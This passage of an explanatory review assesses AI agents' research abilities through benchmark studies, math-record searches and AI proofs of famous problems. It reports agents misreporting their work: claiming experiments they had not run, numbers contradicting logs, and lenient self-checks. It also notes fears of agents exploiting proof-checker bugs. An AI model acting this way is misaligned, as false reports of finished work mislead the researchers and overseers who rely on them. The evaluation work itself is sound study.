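This might mean that models are better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use a model that judges research to train one that does it. The evidence is weak, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A proper test would have to include good papers too.

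The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could have lowered the grades but probably didn't change the verdict, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers. Having only two questions is a more serious limitation. The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were again too small, and it also ended with a negative result and no new method.

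The team left out Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested the same version, those limits may partly explain why Fable 5 achieved nothing in InnovationEval.

### Fifteen follow-ups with conditions set in advance

Shadow evaluations are so small because expert grading takes days per paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to write down their standards beforehand so that a language model could apply them. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, each proposed one or more follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet.

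The 15 tasks are in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields. Some require a better method, such as a way to reconstruct a function from fewer measurements. About half are more exploratory, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. In one, the agent has to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answers become wrong. In another, it has to find where a theory of laser beams in plasma stops matching detailed simulations.

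Each agent got the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue, and all the conditions. It could use the internet and had no time limit. Because agents often stopped early, the harness restarted them up to five times to check and improve their work. Agents had to submit a paper, the code and the logs.

A submission is valid if it passes three tests. Integrity means that the code and logs support every claim in the paper. Completeness means that all the required files and records are included. Sufficiency means that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. Each test has many items, and the submission has to pass every one.

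None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed each test.

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency | At least 90% of sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Five others (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

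The zero partly reflects the strict rule, under which an agent can do well on most items and still fail, as in FrontierCS 2. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items on completeness and sufficiency combined. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked some required record, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. But missing records are not the main explanation, because the agent missed a scientific target in 83 submissions and the analysis was inadequate in 104.

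The integrity failures are more worrying. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the logs, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing submissions as not honest, though some of these faults could be carelessness. Human papers might also do badly on such a strict test, since PaperBench found that researchers' own code was often incomplete or had bugs. Grading a few human papers the same way would show how unusual the agents' errors are.

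Opus 4.8 had seemed much more trustworthy in the shadow evaluations, where the team read its logs and code and found no significant cheating. It even dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In *Into the Unknown*, however, it claimed work it hadn't done in nine of 15 submissions. One possible reason for the difference is that the main agent in the shadow evaluations was told to double-check its helpers, and it caught all five cases in which they had made up or misreported results. The newest models also do better. False claims of finished work appeared in 11 of Claude Opus 5's submissions and two of Opus 5.5's, and in four of GPT-5.6 Sol's and one of GPT-6 Astra's.

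GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its first place may be partly due to a bias towards its own style of work. It graded each submission four times, which reduces random errors but would not remove such a bias.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings each, but left half of these tests out of its schedule. It then used the faulty schedule to write a program that checked for missing results. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and Fable 5 relied on it in every later review. In 34 runs, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying something else, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations had done. An agent's longer runs were no better than its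 shorter ones.

### Records that a computer can check

Mathematics has many questions whose best possible answer is unknown, but where a short calculation can confirm an improvement on the best published one. One example concerns a square grid of numbers between −1 and 1. The aim is to bring every row's sum close to zero by reversing the signs in some of the columns, and the question is how far from zero a row's sum must remain in the worst grid. In October 2026 an AI system called Épi found an 8-by-8 grid in which some row always adds up to at least 5 or at most −5, whichever columns are reversed. A computer can check this instantly because there are only 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose the columns. The grid raises the lower bound on a quantity called the Spencer constant from 7/√17 (about 1.70) to 5/√8 (about 1.77).

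Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made this sort of search well known in 2025. A language model writes programs that construct a solution, another program scores them, and a fixed algorithm chooses which earlier attempts to show the model next. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result on about a fifth of its first set of more than 50 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, on a set of 67 problems, AlphaEvolve improved the result on 23 (34%), matched it on 36 (54%) and fell short on the other eight (12%). Most of the gains were small. Where AlphaEvolve matched the known result, the model may have remembered the solution or found it independently, and on some problems the known solution may already be the best possible.

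In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent runs the search itself. It decides which past attempts to look at, runs its own experiments and submits candidates, and a database records everything it has tried. One of the results is on the first autocorrelation inequality, which can be explained using random numbers. If you pick a number at random from an interval of length 1/2, pick a second in the same way and add them, some sums are likelier than others, so the graph of their probability density has a peak. The problem is to find how low you can make that peak by changing how likely each number is. The peak has a height of 2 if all numbers in the interval are equally likely, and any rule with a lower peak proves a better upper bound on the lowest possible height.

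AgentDiscover lowered the peak to 1.50274 with Claude Opus 5 and a budget of $100. The best published bound was 1.50287, so the improvement is about 0.009%. CORAL, a rival system that the researchers ran with the same model and budget, reached 1.50282. The agent could search the web while working on this problem, so it may have started from somebody else's solution. The record is real, since anyone can verify it, but an improvement this small doesn't need a new idea.

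Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, report 120 records, from work over a few days with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Before each search they fixed a program to check the solutions, the best known value, and the smallest gain that would count:

accept a solution if it is valid and (best known value − new value) ≥ smallest gain that counts

This applies to quantities where lower is better. Requiring a minimum gain stops the agent from claiming a record that comes only from rounding, which would have helped the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun.

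Of the 120 records, 97 are for packing shapes into other shapes, so the achievement is narrower than it sounds. In one, Épi started from a published arrangement of 34 pentagons in a triangle and shortened the triangle's side from 12.9814 to 12.9756, a reduction of 0.04%. Many of these packings may have received little attention. Calculating Épi's success rate would also require knowing how many problems it tried.

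A few of the other results are more interesting. The Cohn–Elkies method gives upper limits on how densely spheres can be packed in any number of dimensions, and mathematicians want to know when its best limit equals the true maximum density. Épi showed that it doesn't in 10 or 11 dimensions, so settling those cases will take another method. In 10 dimensions, the method can never give a limit below 0.05643 (in one standard unit), and researchers had already proved by other means that the true value is at most 0.05624. Épi also proved a special case of Tuza's conjecture, which is about removing all the triangles from a network, by checking 560 types of network that earlier arguments hadn't covered. It then used a published lemma to extend the result to infinitely many networks.

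Automatic checking is reliable only if the scoring program is sound. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several scoring programs from earlier work gave high scores to solutions that didn't solve the problem. When they fixed the program for a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover's own best score fell from 0.926 to 0.795.

### Famous problems

In 2026 AI systems also began to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from AI. In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

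OpenAI released 377 results in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt. One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

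The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, followed in November. It says that certain points of the Riemann zeta function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps all the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had made with Claude.

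The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly this statement. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, in case one had a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and how some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being told to. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof was his own, which comes with a proof that it works correctly.

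These results are much stronger evidence of discovery than any benchmark score. Nobody had the answers, so the models can't have memorized them. A proof that passes the checks is also correct regardless of its style.

These results are weaker evidence of what AI can discover alone. Alpöge guided Claude for months, although *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Before the Navier–Stokes proof, two human researchers had developed a programme for showing that fluids can break down in this way. Two others, one of them Alpöge, had extended it with AI agents' help and posted related results the day before OpenAI's announcement. The origin of OpenAI's ideas is still in dispute. The October results that came from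 a single prompt are better evidence of independent work.

No human has read the whole Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempts at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so this isn't a proof. That seems to be a disagreement about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true either way. But they have a point that mathematicians want to understand a proof, and EurekaBench found a similar gap in science between correct predictions and insight. Some AI proofs do give people insight. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, and that one called its implications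 "staggering".

### Why agents can prove theorems but not write a good paper

It seems strange that AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that nine agents fail all 135 attempts at a follow-up paper. Better models can explain at most part of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models for some of the mathematics, and the shadow evaluations used models that newer ones have since replaced. But Épi set its records with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, AgentDiscover used Claude Opus 5, and all three models scored zero on *Into the Unknown*. So the same models can improve on published mathematics and fail at open-ended research, though a new packing is much less impressive than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

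Much of the difference probably comes from how the work is checked. The agents in *Into the Unknown* mostly failed because they were too easily satisfied with their own work. A proof checker prevents this by rejecting every faulty step and showing where the fault is. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had a critic, which repeatedly told them that their papers weren't good enough. But it mixed major and minor complaints in one long list, and the agents could always respond by adding another caveat, which wouldn't fix a gap in a Lean proof.

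The NanoGPT speedrun supports this explanation because it is experimental work rather than mathematics. It has a clear measure of success, and agents that could do thousands of training runs beat a human record. InnovationEval also had a clear measure, but its agents did badly. Each attempt took a lot of resources, so agents could make far fewer, and the results were noisy.

Trying a mathematical idea takes only the tokens needed to think it through and check it, so agents can work through many ideas even if nearly all of them are wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude came up with more than 600 initial ideas and started about 60 helper agents. The Navier–Stokes run took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. By an outside estimate, a customer would pay several million dollars or more for that run, at least a thousand times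 the $3,000 budget each agent had in the shadow evaluations. Nobody has spent that much on a shadow evaluation, and it might not help much with the models tested there, since Opus 4.8 used less than half of its $3,000.

The mathematical successes are also a selection. A benchmark counts every attempt, whereas a company can try thousands of problems and announce only the ones it solves. Calculating a success rate for the 377 October results would require knowing how many problems OpenAI's models attempted and how much computing they used on the failures. AlphaEvolve's results are easier to interpret because its developers reported the problems on which it fell short. Anthropic also disclosed that its August attempt missed its target, and it published *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account of the work that Claude wrote from its own logs. Selection can make AI look more reliable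 than it is, but one correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that a person and an AI system can find one, however many other attempts failed.

The tasks also differ in what the agent has to decide. Erdős and Riemann stated their problems precisely, and everyone agrees on what would count as a solution. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide what would be an interesting answer, how much evidence it needed, and when to give up on an approach. The experts complained mainly about these decisions. This suggests that agents lack research judgment, and that famous conjectures require less of it because mathematicians have already done that part of the work. But no study has tested this explanation by varying the precision of the question while keeping the model, the budget and the quality of the checking the same.

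One way to test it would be to give agents a vague question in mathematics. The agents could still check each proof, but would have to decide for themselves which theorems were worth proving. Mathematicians would then grade the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira did something similar with groups of agents, but can't yet say how much of the output is new or useful. They estimate that reviewing all of it would take them months.
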